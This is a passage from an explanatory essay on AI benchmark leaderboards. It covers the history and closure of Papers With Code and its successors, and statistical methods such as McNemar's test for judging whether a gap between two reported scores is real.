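- A fifth team publishes a score of 85%. Team A follows the table closely and may notice first, but would lose the lead by adding the new score. If the fifth team doesn't know about the leaderboard, the entry depends on a volunteer.
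- Team A's score turns out to be three points too high. Team B has a good reason to report this, because the correction would put it first.
- Team C's score is also three points too high. Correcting it would leave the ranking unchanged, so neither C nor its rivals have much reason to bother.

If a leaderboard lists a team's score too low, the team will probably fix it. The remaining errors should therefore tend to be scores that are too high, especially below the top few places.

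### What the work costs

Curation is the main cost of a table of reported scores. Rogge said in the talk that hundreds of papers appear on arXiv every day. Suppose 100 of them contain results worth entering, with seven results each, about the average in the papers that annotators labelled for AxCell. At five minutes per result, the work would take

100 × 7 × 5 = 3,500 minutes

or about 58 hours a day, enough for seven full-time curators with no days off. If AI agents entered the results and a person spent one minute checking each, the checking alone would take almost 12 hours a day. A lone maintainer has to leave out papers or check only some of the entries.

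A leaderboard that runs models itself has fewer rows to fill but pays for the computing on each one. One ARC Prize run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $19,000. Hugging Face used 300 of Nvidia's powerful H100 processors to retest the main open models for the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard. Operators pay again whenever they replace an outdated benchmark, because the older models need new scores.

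The two kinds of leaderboard also decline differently when money or interest runs out. If an operator stops running models, new rows stop appearing. On an openly edited table, visitors can keep adding rows after the staff have stopped checking them, so the page may look maintained for some time.

### The sale of Papers With Code

Atlas ML, the company behind Papers With Code, wanted software to be accessible to everyone, "not just large technology companies", according to its mission statement, quoted by Dynamically Typed in 2019. Its founders sold the company to Facebook that December.

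Robert Stojnic, one of the two founders, praised Facebook's record of publishing code and models and cited "a strong strategic alignment", according to the deals database MergerLinks (2019). The founders also said that joining Facebook would "further accelerate our growth", the technology news site DevClass reported. CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) quotes their promise that Papers With Code would "remain a neutral, open and free resource". CodeSOTA competes for the old site's users, so its account of the closure deserves some caution.

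Facebook didn't disclose the price, which unnamed sources put at $40 million, according to IBTimes. Modjeska, in *Why Did Facebook Acquire Another AI Startup (Atlas ML)?*, suggested that the company would gain faster testing for its own products, a pool of developers to recruit from, and control over access to AI code. This was an outside analyst's guess, and the point about control looks weak because Papers With Code mostly linked to papers on arXiv and code on GitHub, which anyone could still reach directly. Even so, a Hacker News commenter in 2020 was uncomfortable that Facebook controlled an index of mostly academic research.

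The site became more useful at first. In 2020 the NeurIPS conference adopted the site's checklist for releasing code, and that October arXiv began showing the site's code links on preprint pages. This made the site part of how researchers normally published and found papers.

### Decline and closure

Jeff Smith handled Facebook's purchase of Papers With Code and then managed the team. In the June 2026 discussion of nielz_r's post, Smith wrote that it was "super sad" to see the company abandon the original mission and let the site "rot". This is the most direct evidence about the decline, because Smith managed the team for at least part of that time. But Smith didn't say in the comment when or why the neglect began.

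Smith complained that the site was neglected, not that it was biased. The founders' promise of neutrality had addressed an obvious worry about bias, since Facebook's own models appeared in the rankings. But a site can be neutral, open and free without anyone maintaining it, and the promise as quoted didn't mention staff or money.

The site was still receiving some updates in the winter of 2024–25, when Xu and colleagues saw it add three of the ten popular datasets they had listed as missing. In June 2025, a user of the Reddit forum r/MachineLearning looked up papers on CIFAR and found that the text had been replaced with spam that nobody had removed. The user saved copies of eight affected pages and concluded that someone had "compromised" the site. Spammers may have broken in, but they wouldn't have needed to, because any registered user could edit the pages.

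Papers With Code closed on 24 July 2025, according to Coursera. CodeSOTA says that Meta gave no notice, and that users saw server errors and garbled text and got no answers to their questions on GitHub. CSPaper, a forum for computer scientists, reported at the time that the site's address began to redirect to GitHub on 26 July.

The address later led to Trending Papers, a page on Hugging Face. According to Coursera, Hugging Face and Meta announced a partnership the day after the closure. Trending Papers replaced one part of the old site by listing popular new papers with links to their code, but it had no result tables. A reader looking for the best score on a benchmark instead found a list of that week's popular papers. The redirect also caused confusion about ownership, and at least one participant in the 2026 discussion had assumed that Hugging Face bought the site.

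### What the archive saved

The tables survived because Papers With Code had published its data under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt it if they credit the source and share the result on the same terms. The data files stayed on GitHub, and a user called christopher put a public copy on Hugging Face, with files from the end of July 2025.

Other parts of the service were harder to copy. The programming interface, which let other software request papers and results, stopped responding in July 2025. CodeSOTA's *The Papers with Code API, and what replaced it* (2026) says that no single service replaces it and suggests a different substitute for each function, some of them CodeSOTA's own pages.

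The archive also preserves the site's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues corrected 45 of its leaderboards themselves while the site was running. Someone who finds an error now can fix only their own copy, and the error remains in all the others, including any new site that started from the old data.

### Volunteers and competitors

People began offering replacements within weeks. Ecosyste.ms' *paperswithcode/paperswithcode issues and pull requests* lists ten messages users left on the project's GitHub page. One is titled "Bring back the website", and three propose an open replacement. Another asks the owners to mark the project as inactive if they have abandoned it, and two are spam. All ten were still open about half a year later.

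Volunteer projects can stall when one person runs out of spare time. In the 2026 discussion, someone suggested a different kind of site, a collection of papers from any field with code that is easy to rerun. A programmer with the username jekude had started one, but "life got in the way". Another participant, marcindulak, finished a much smaller project, a feed of new arXiv papers that link to a code-hosting site. The program looks for web addresses such as github.com, so some matches will be wrong. Because it covers two subject areas and collects no scores, it needs few resources to run, and anyone can copy the program and host their own feed if marcindulak stops.

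CodeSOTA is more ambitious and promises that every submission will include code and that "if it does not run, the row does not publish". On the same page, it makes an exception for closed models and other tests that it can't repeat exactly. For those, it publishes a dated source, the prompt and a copy of the developer's description. The exception is sensible, but it means that a published row may not have been reproduced. In April 2026 the page still recommended the Open LLM Leaderboard as a source for language models, more than a year after Hugging Face had retired it.

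Few Papers With Code readers seem to have moved to CodeSOTA. CodeSOTA's *The Data Flywheel* reports about 12,600 visitors over 12 months, just over 1% of the roughly one million users a month that Taylor recalls Papers With Code having at its height. CodeSOTA grew by 71% in March 2026, but from a very low base.

Leaderboard entries can be misleading when nobody edits them. On several leaderboards at Wizwand, another site with tables of results, the record holder is listed as "Our". Authors commonly use that label for their own method in a paper's results table, where its meaning is clear, but on a leaderboard it doesn't identify the method. Two unrelated methods called "Our" then look like one very successful system.

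### The revival

Rogge's revival at paperswithcode.co, which opened in May 2026, has an advantage over the volunteer projects because its maintainer works for a company with an interest in the result. But it began as something of a side project. In the talk about automation, Rogge mentioned it last, among the team's "other efforts", and said that it was at its present address "for now".

By August the site looked more like a company project. *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search* (Rogge, 2026) described a new search engine covering more than 110,000 papers. It finds exact titles and related papers that use different words, and AI agents can search it through a command-line tool. The search runs on the three Hugging Face services named in the title, so the post also advertises them. Hugging Face gives the site computing power that a volunteer would struggle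 to afford, but the site would need a new host if the company lost interest.

The figure of 110,000 is for papers in the search index and doesn't show how many have leaderboard scores. Indexing a paper doesn't require judging its tables, so the index can grow much faster than the leaderboards. The August post shows that the site was under active development three months after launch, but it is too early to say whether it will last. Smith welcomed the revival and called Hugging Face a "better than average steward" of community resources.

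### Why Hugging Face retired its own leaderboard

Hugging Face had already retired one popular leaderboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard, in March 2025. It had tested other people's models for the leaderboard at its own expense. A staff member, burtenshaw, announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several run by other groups, including Chatbot Arena and GAIA. In the post, burtenshaw argued that sharing the work would be more sustainable than "leaning on a single company to evaluate all LLMs".

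In a reply, one user who trained models objected that the recommended leaderboards mostly covered models from large providers, and that independent developers had lost the place where they could compare their work with everyone else's. The user had a personal stake, claiming to have built the top model of its type, but the objection is fair. Someone who fine-tunes a small model at home can't expect Chatbot Arena to collect thousands of votes on it. The user also suggested a paid leaderboard for the largest models because they cost so much to test. The announcement didn't mention cost, though "share the load" suggests that the burden was part of the reason.

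Hugging Face has since moved from evaluating models itself to hosting other people's evaluations. Its evaluation team now encourages outsiders to build leaderboards, according to the company's *OpenEvals*. Community Evals continues this shift.

Hugging Face also kept the old records, and its *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds about 7,000 public datasets from the leaderboard's first version. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, announced on its *Leaderboards* site that it would stop accepting submissions at the end of April 2025 and that it planned to keep past results on display. Both cases suggest that a leaderboard can end without much harm to its readers if the operator gives notice and leaves the results where people can find them.

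### Which arrangement lasts?

| Arrangement | Independence | Who pays | If a key party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, such as Meta with Papers With Code | Weak if the owner's models are in the ranking | The owner | The site can close overnight |
| One maintainer, as at CodeSOTA | Depends on the person and their income | Mostly the maintainer, in time | Updates stop |
| A coalition, such as EvalEval | Stronger, because members can check each other | The members | The others can continue, perhaps with less data |
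| Scores stored with each model, as in Community Evals | Mixed, because a model's owner can hide scores | Whoever runs the tests, with the host paying for storage | One contributor matters little, but the host matters a great deal |

The revived Papers With Code combines the first two arrangements, since it depends on both Hugging Face's support and Rogge's attention. Having a second person who could check entries would make it much safer.

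A coalition looks like the most independent kind of operator. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes the EvalEval coalition's work with the UK AI Security Institute to make results reproducible. The institute is a government body and has no model of its own to promote. But a coalition can depend heavily on one supplier. Most of the runs in Every Eval Ever, EvalEval's shared repository, came from alphaXiv. If alphaXiv closed, the existing records would remain, but far fewer new ones might be added.

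Storing scores with each model spreads the work most widely. No curator has to keep up with the whole field, and the scores remain when a contributor leaves. But the scores all sit on the site of one company, Hugging Face, which also hosts Trending Papers, the revived Papers With Code, christopher's copy of the old data and the archive of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face may manage them well, but the field again depends on a single company, which burtenshaw hoped to avoid.

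Keeping regular public copies of the data with more than one host is a cheap protection under any of these arrangements. Papers With Code's tables survived because it had an open licence and public data files, but volunteers had no right to use its web address, where most of its readers arrived from search engines. A community that wants its leaderboard to continue after the owner stops running it would have to agree in advance on who gets the address.

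## When can two entries be compared?

Suppose a leaderboard lists System A at 84.1% and System B at 85.0% on a test of 2,000 questions, so B leads by 18 questions. B may be better, but it may also have been lucky, or the two scores may come from tests that differed in some way. Gaps of this size are common near the top of real leaderboards.

### A procedure in four steps

| Step | What to check | What could go wrong in the example |
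|---|---|---|
| 1. Same test | Dataset version, split, metric and harness | The makers drop 40 questions with wrong answer keys, which both systems had "failed", and rescore only A. It now has 1,682 out of 1,960, or 85.8%, and leads |
| 2. Same conditions | Training data, attempts, tools and computing budget | B had two attempts at each question. With a second attempt, A would need to rescue only 18 of its 318 failures to draw level |
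| 3. Who ran each test | Developer, rival or outsider | B's developer published the best of ten equally good versions, which could add about 1.2 points by luck |
| 4. Noise | Whether the gap is larger than chance would usually produce | See below |

Following this order saves work, because a mismatch in step 1 usually rules out the comparison. For example, no statistical test can make a development score comparable to a test score.

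Differences in step 2 matter less if the reader takes them into account. If entry B can search the web and entry A can't, the scores still show which complete system did better, which may be all a customer needs to know, but not which has the better language model.

A comparison is most reliable when one organisation runs both systems with the same settings. It is least reliable when a developer reports the scores for both its own system and a rival's, because the rival's score may be a weak baseline.

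Leaderboards often omit the details a reader needs for the first two steps. The linked paper may include them, perhaps in an appendix. If it doesn't, a gap of 0.9 points means very little, since changing the evaluation harness alone moved one model's MMLU score by about 15 points.

### Is the gap larger than the noise?

Suppose A and B pass the first three steps. The 2,000 questions are still only a sample of all the questions the makers could have written, and another sample would have given slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the gap between two independent scores, which here is

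√(0.841 × 0.159 / 2,000 + 0.850 × 0.150 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0114

or 1.14 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 2.2 points. B's true lead could therefore be anywhere from −1.3 to 3.1 points, and the order is undecided.

This calculation is too cautious, because it treats the scores as if each system had answered a different set of questions. A and B answered the same ones, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. A reader who has each system's answers can instead count only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. Questions that both got right, or both got wrong, "carry no information about a difference between them", as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) puts it.

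Let *b* be the number of questions that only B got right and *c* the number that only A got right. Then

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

Statisticians call this McNemar's test. Many papers report the square of *z* instead of *z* itself. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens about one time in 20 when the systems are equally good.

B's lead is always *b* − *c* = 18, but the number of disagreements can vary a great deal.

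| Disagreements | Only B right | Only A right | *z* | B's lead, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 522 | 270 | 252 | 0.8 | 0.9 ± 2.2 points |
| 256 | 137 | 119 | 1.1 | 0.9 ± 1.6 points |
| 100 | 59 | 41 | 1.8 | 0.9 ± 1.0 points |
| 60 | 39 | 21 | 2.3 | 0.9 ± 0.8 points |

If the systems are equally good, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin. In 100 tosses, the difference between heads and tails is typically about √100 = 10, so a lead of 18 (59 to 41) is unusual but not rare, and the result is inconclusive. In 60 tosses, the difference is typically about 7.7, so the same lead (39 to 21) is harder to explain by chance and is statistically significant.

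The result doesn't depend on the approximation. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with one of Meta's Llama models, uses an exact version of the test, based on coin-toss probabilities. By this test, chance alone would split A and B at least as unevenly as 59 to 41 about 9% of the time, and at least as unevenly as 39 to 21 about 3% of the time.

The top row shows roughly what would happen if the systems' mistakes were unrelated, so its margin matches the first calculation. Real systems tend to fail on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the gap, calculated question by question, is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For B that is 0.8 points, which implies about 256 disagreements and a *z* of 1.1. Systems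 that disagree on only 100 or 60 questions are unusually similar, perhaps two versions of the same model.

The rule is useful when a leaderboard gives only scores. On this test, a lead would need to be about 1.6 points to be significant, so a 0.9-point lead is not enough. Wang's data came only from tests with answers marked right or wrong, and the rule may not hold for other kinds of test.

A larger test would help, but by Miller's formula it would need about 12,400 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.9 points between typical systems. If the systems disagreed on only 5% of questions, as in the third row, about 4,800 would be enough.

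### What the test leaves out

McNemar's test compares two trained models, not the methods used to build them. If B's developers trained it again from a different random starting point, its score would change. Suppose retraining typically moves each system's score by half a point. The gap between the two systems would then typically move by about 0.7 points, and combining this with the noise from the questions lowers the *z* of 2.3 to about 1.1. A researcher deciding which method to build on has to account for this variation, though someone choosing between two released models can ignore it.

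Wang compared models that differed only in their random training seed. If the seed made no real difference, about 5% of the pairs should have shown a statistically significant gap. The share was higher on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. So a significant gap between two models can come from the seed alone, and how often it does depends on the benchmark.

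The test also assumes that the questions are independent. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten languages each, and a model that fails a problem in one language will probably fail it in others. Miller found that accounting for this dependence nearly doubled the standard error of a model's score, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The standard error tripled on DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage. If the standard error of the gap between A and B also nearly doubled, a *z* of 2.3 would fall to about 1.2.

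Comparing many systems also creates false winners. A leaderboard of 20 systems has 190 pairs, and if all 20 were equally good, about nine or ten pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) corrects for this in its comparisons of language models. After the correction, most differences remained significant, but those between models with nearly equal scores did not.

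Other sources of error, such as the wording of the prompt, may be even larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Correcting an error of that size would reduce a *z* of 2.3 to between 0.9 and 1.4.

Part of the noise comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, and averaging several answers reduces it fairly easily. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 8 points to be told apart with one answer per problem, but only by 2 to 4 points with many answers. Averaging takes more computing time but needs no new questions.

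### The case for publishing every answer

McNemar's test needs the number of items that each system alone got right, which a reader can't work out from two overall scores. Authors can report these two counts in very little space. *IRC-Bench* (2026), a test of identifying people, places and other things from hints in personal stories, gives them for each of its main comparisons. For instance, GPT-4o got 400 items right only when its prompt included worked examples, and 120 only when it didn't. These two counts are enough to calculate a *z* of about 12.

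Publishing counts for each pair becomes unwieldy on a leaderboard, since 50 systems make 1,225 pairs. A list for each system showing which questions it got right and wrong is simpler. For 2,000 questions, each list can be stored in 250 bytes, at one bit per question.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues go further in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). They want evaluators to routinely publish the questions, the test conditions and the models' full responses. To show that this is feasible, they built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

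Jiang and colleagues' best example of what an average can hide is a test of basic deduction from the bAbI collection. A typical question says that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When they grouped the questions by which models got them right, questions with the same answer mostly fell into the same group. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" were in another. A model's score therefore seems to depend partly on which animals it tends to name, and two models with the same score could differ in how well they reason.

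One objection is that publishing questions and answers makes contamination more likely. Jiang and colleagues reply that developers can also use the published questions to filter their training data, and that evaluators can delay publication or restrict access. This reply is only partly convincing, because developers have to be willing to filter. But McNemar's test needs only the marks and a reliable way to match them between the two entries, so the questions can stay private. If a hidden test is still in use, even the marks give developers some feedback, so it makes sense to delay publishing them.

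The other objection is that someone has to convert, check and store the files, even though evaluators already have the responses and don't need to rerun anything. Jiang and colleagues accept that maintaining a shared archive takes lasting effort by many people.

### What a record has to hold

Every Eval Ever, a shared repository of evaluation results, has a standard format that covers most of the evaluation procedure. Each record describes one run of one model in five blocks.

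| Block | What it holds | Step it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, their relationship to the model's developer, and whether the contributor ran it or copied the score | 3 |
| Model | The model's name and developer, and the service or software that ran it | 1 and 2 |
| Settings | Temperature, maximum output length, tools and similar details | 2 |
| Results | The dataset, metric and score, whether lower is better, and any margin of error | 1 and 4 |
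| Answers (optional) | Each question, response and mark, in a separate file | 4 |

The record also names the harness. The separate file can include a code for each question, computed from the text of the question and its correct answer. If the same code appears in two files, it refers to the same question in both, even if the numbering has changed.

The format requires a contributor to name the dataset but not the split, and it accepts "unknown" as the harness's version. The settings are also optional. The standard fields don't cover what data the model was trained on, so a reader would have to look elsewhere for that part of step 2.

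Nobody can edit a record once the repository has accepted it. Batzner and colleagues explain that a change would undermine any analysis that had already used the record. If B's 85.0% turns out to be a typing error for 84.0%, a new record gives the right score, and the old one stays in place with a link to its replacement. If the whole run was faulty, the maintainers mark the record as retracted and give a reason, but don't delete it.

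If two sound runs disagree, the repository keeps both. The maintainers can mark a record as disputed and link to the discussion, but they don't decide which score is right. Batzner and colleagues call these rules a proposal because nobody had disputed a record when they wrote them. The rules also have no effect on scores that other leaderboards have already copied.

### One name, several tests

Step 1 is harder than it looks because a benchmark's name can refer to several different measurements. The website Evaluation Cards displays records from Every Eval Ever with added explanations, and it gives each score a path with up to five levels. Reuel and colleagues illustrate the path with the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH.

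| Level | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that reports several benchmarks together, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with its scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

A score on all of MATH-500 and a score on its advanced questions have different paths, so a reader can see they don't belong in one ranking. The path also distinguishes averages from scores on single tests. One GPT-4o record from the HELM leaderboards contains five benchmark scores and their mean. Evaluation Cards files each score under its own benchmark and keeps the mean out of its general rankings.

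The path records what someone measured, but not how they measured it. In the same paper, Artificial Analysis's score for GPT-5 on MATH-500 is 98.9%, not 99.4%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Software assigns the paths, and it makes mistakes. Reuel and colleagues checked random samples of 200 names each for models, metrics and benchmarks. The software had identified 98.3% of the models correctly, but only 86.7% of the metrics and 77.4% of the benchmarks. It may be more accurate for well-known benchmarks, because obscure names counted as much as common ones in the samples. Even so, a reader comparing two close scores should check the original name, which the site keeps.

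### Empty fields

The fields in both projects are useful only if people fill them in. Batzner and colleagues found results in 31 different formats. On average across these formats, only 23% of records gave the temperature and 27% named the service that ran the model. Reuel and colleagues print a record, from the software company Writer, of a Kimi model's score on GPQA Diamond. The score of 84.3% is precise enough to show that the model got 167 of 198 questions right, but the settings block is empty.

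The designers of both projects chose to accept partial records. A strict standard would shut out most existing results, and Reuel and colleagues note that few people have adopted earlier forms and checklists. A partial record still gives the model, the score and usually the source, and shows what is missing. A researcher who needs the harness can filter out the records that don't name it.

This is a good argument for a catalogue but a weaker one for a ranking, because an incomplete record can take first place as easily as a complete one. There is also little sign that developers fill visible gaps out of embarrassment, since their own scores had the emptiest records. A leaderboard could accept every record but rank only those that include the settings.

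Complete documentation can also make an evaluation look more trustworthy than it is. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present it as proof that the evaluation is good, although a team can document a poor test thoroughly.

### What weak data is good enough for

Using a leaderboard to find methods and papers requires the least accuracy. Someone new to speech recognition can use one to learn which datasets people use, which methods they have tried and where the code is. A score that is two points too high does little harm, because the reader will go on to the paper anyway, but the task and the link have to be right.

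Two entries can also be compared despite considerable noise if their scores are far enough apart. *DRBENCHER* (2026) tests AI agents on 268 questions that require them to look up facts and calculate with them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and GPT-5.2 scored 10.6%, a gap that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 times. How large the gap must be depends on the kind of test. Ten points may be plenty if the same team ran both systems in the same way, as here, but may not be enough for two agents from different sources, because the software around an agent can change its score by 35 points or more.

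Comparing entries with close scores requires almost all the details of the test procedure, and entries copied from different papers rarely include them. Even when one team tested three models on the same 268 questions, neither Gemini Flash (18.4%) nor Llama 4 Maverick (17.9%) was significantly behind Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who knows only that System A scored 84.1% and System B 85.0% should treat them as tied and choose on other grounds, such as price or speed.
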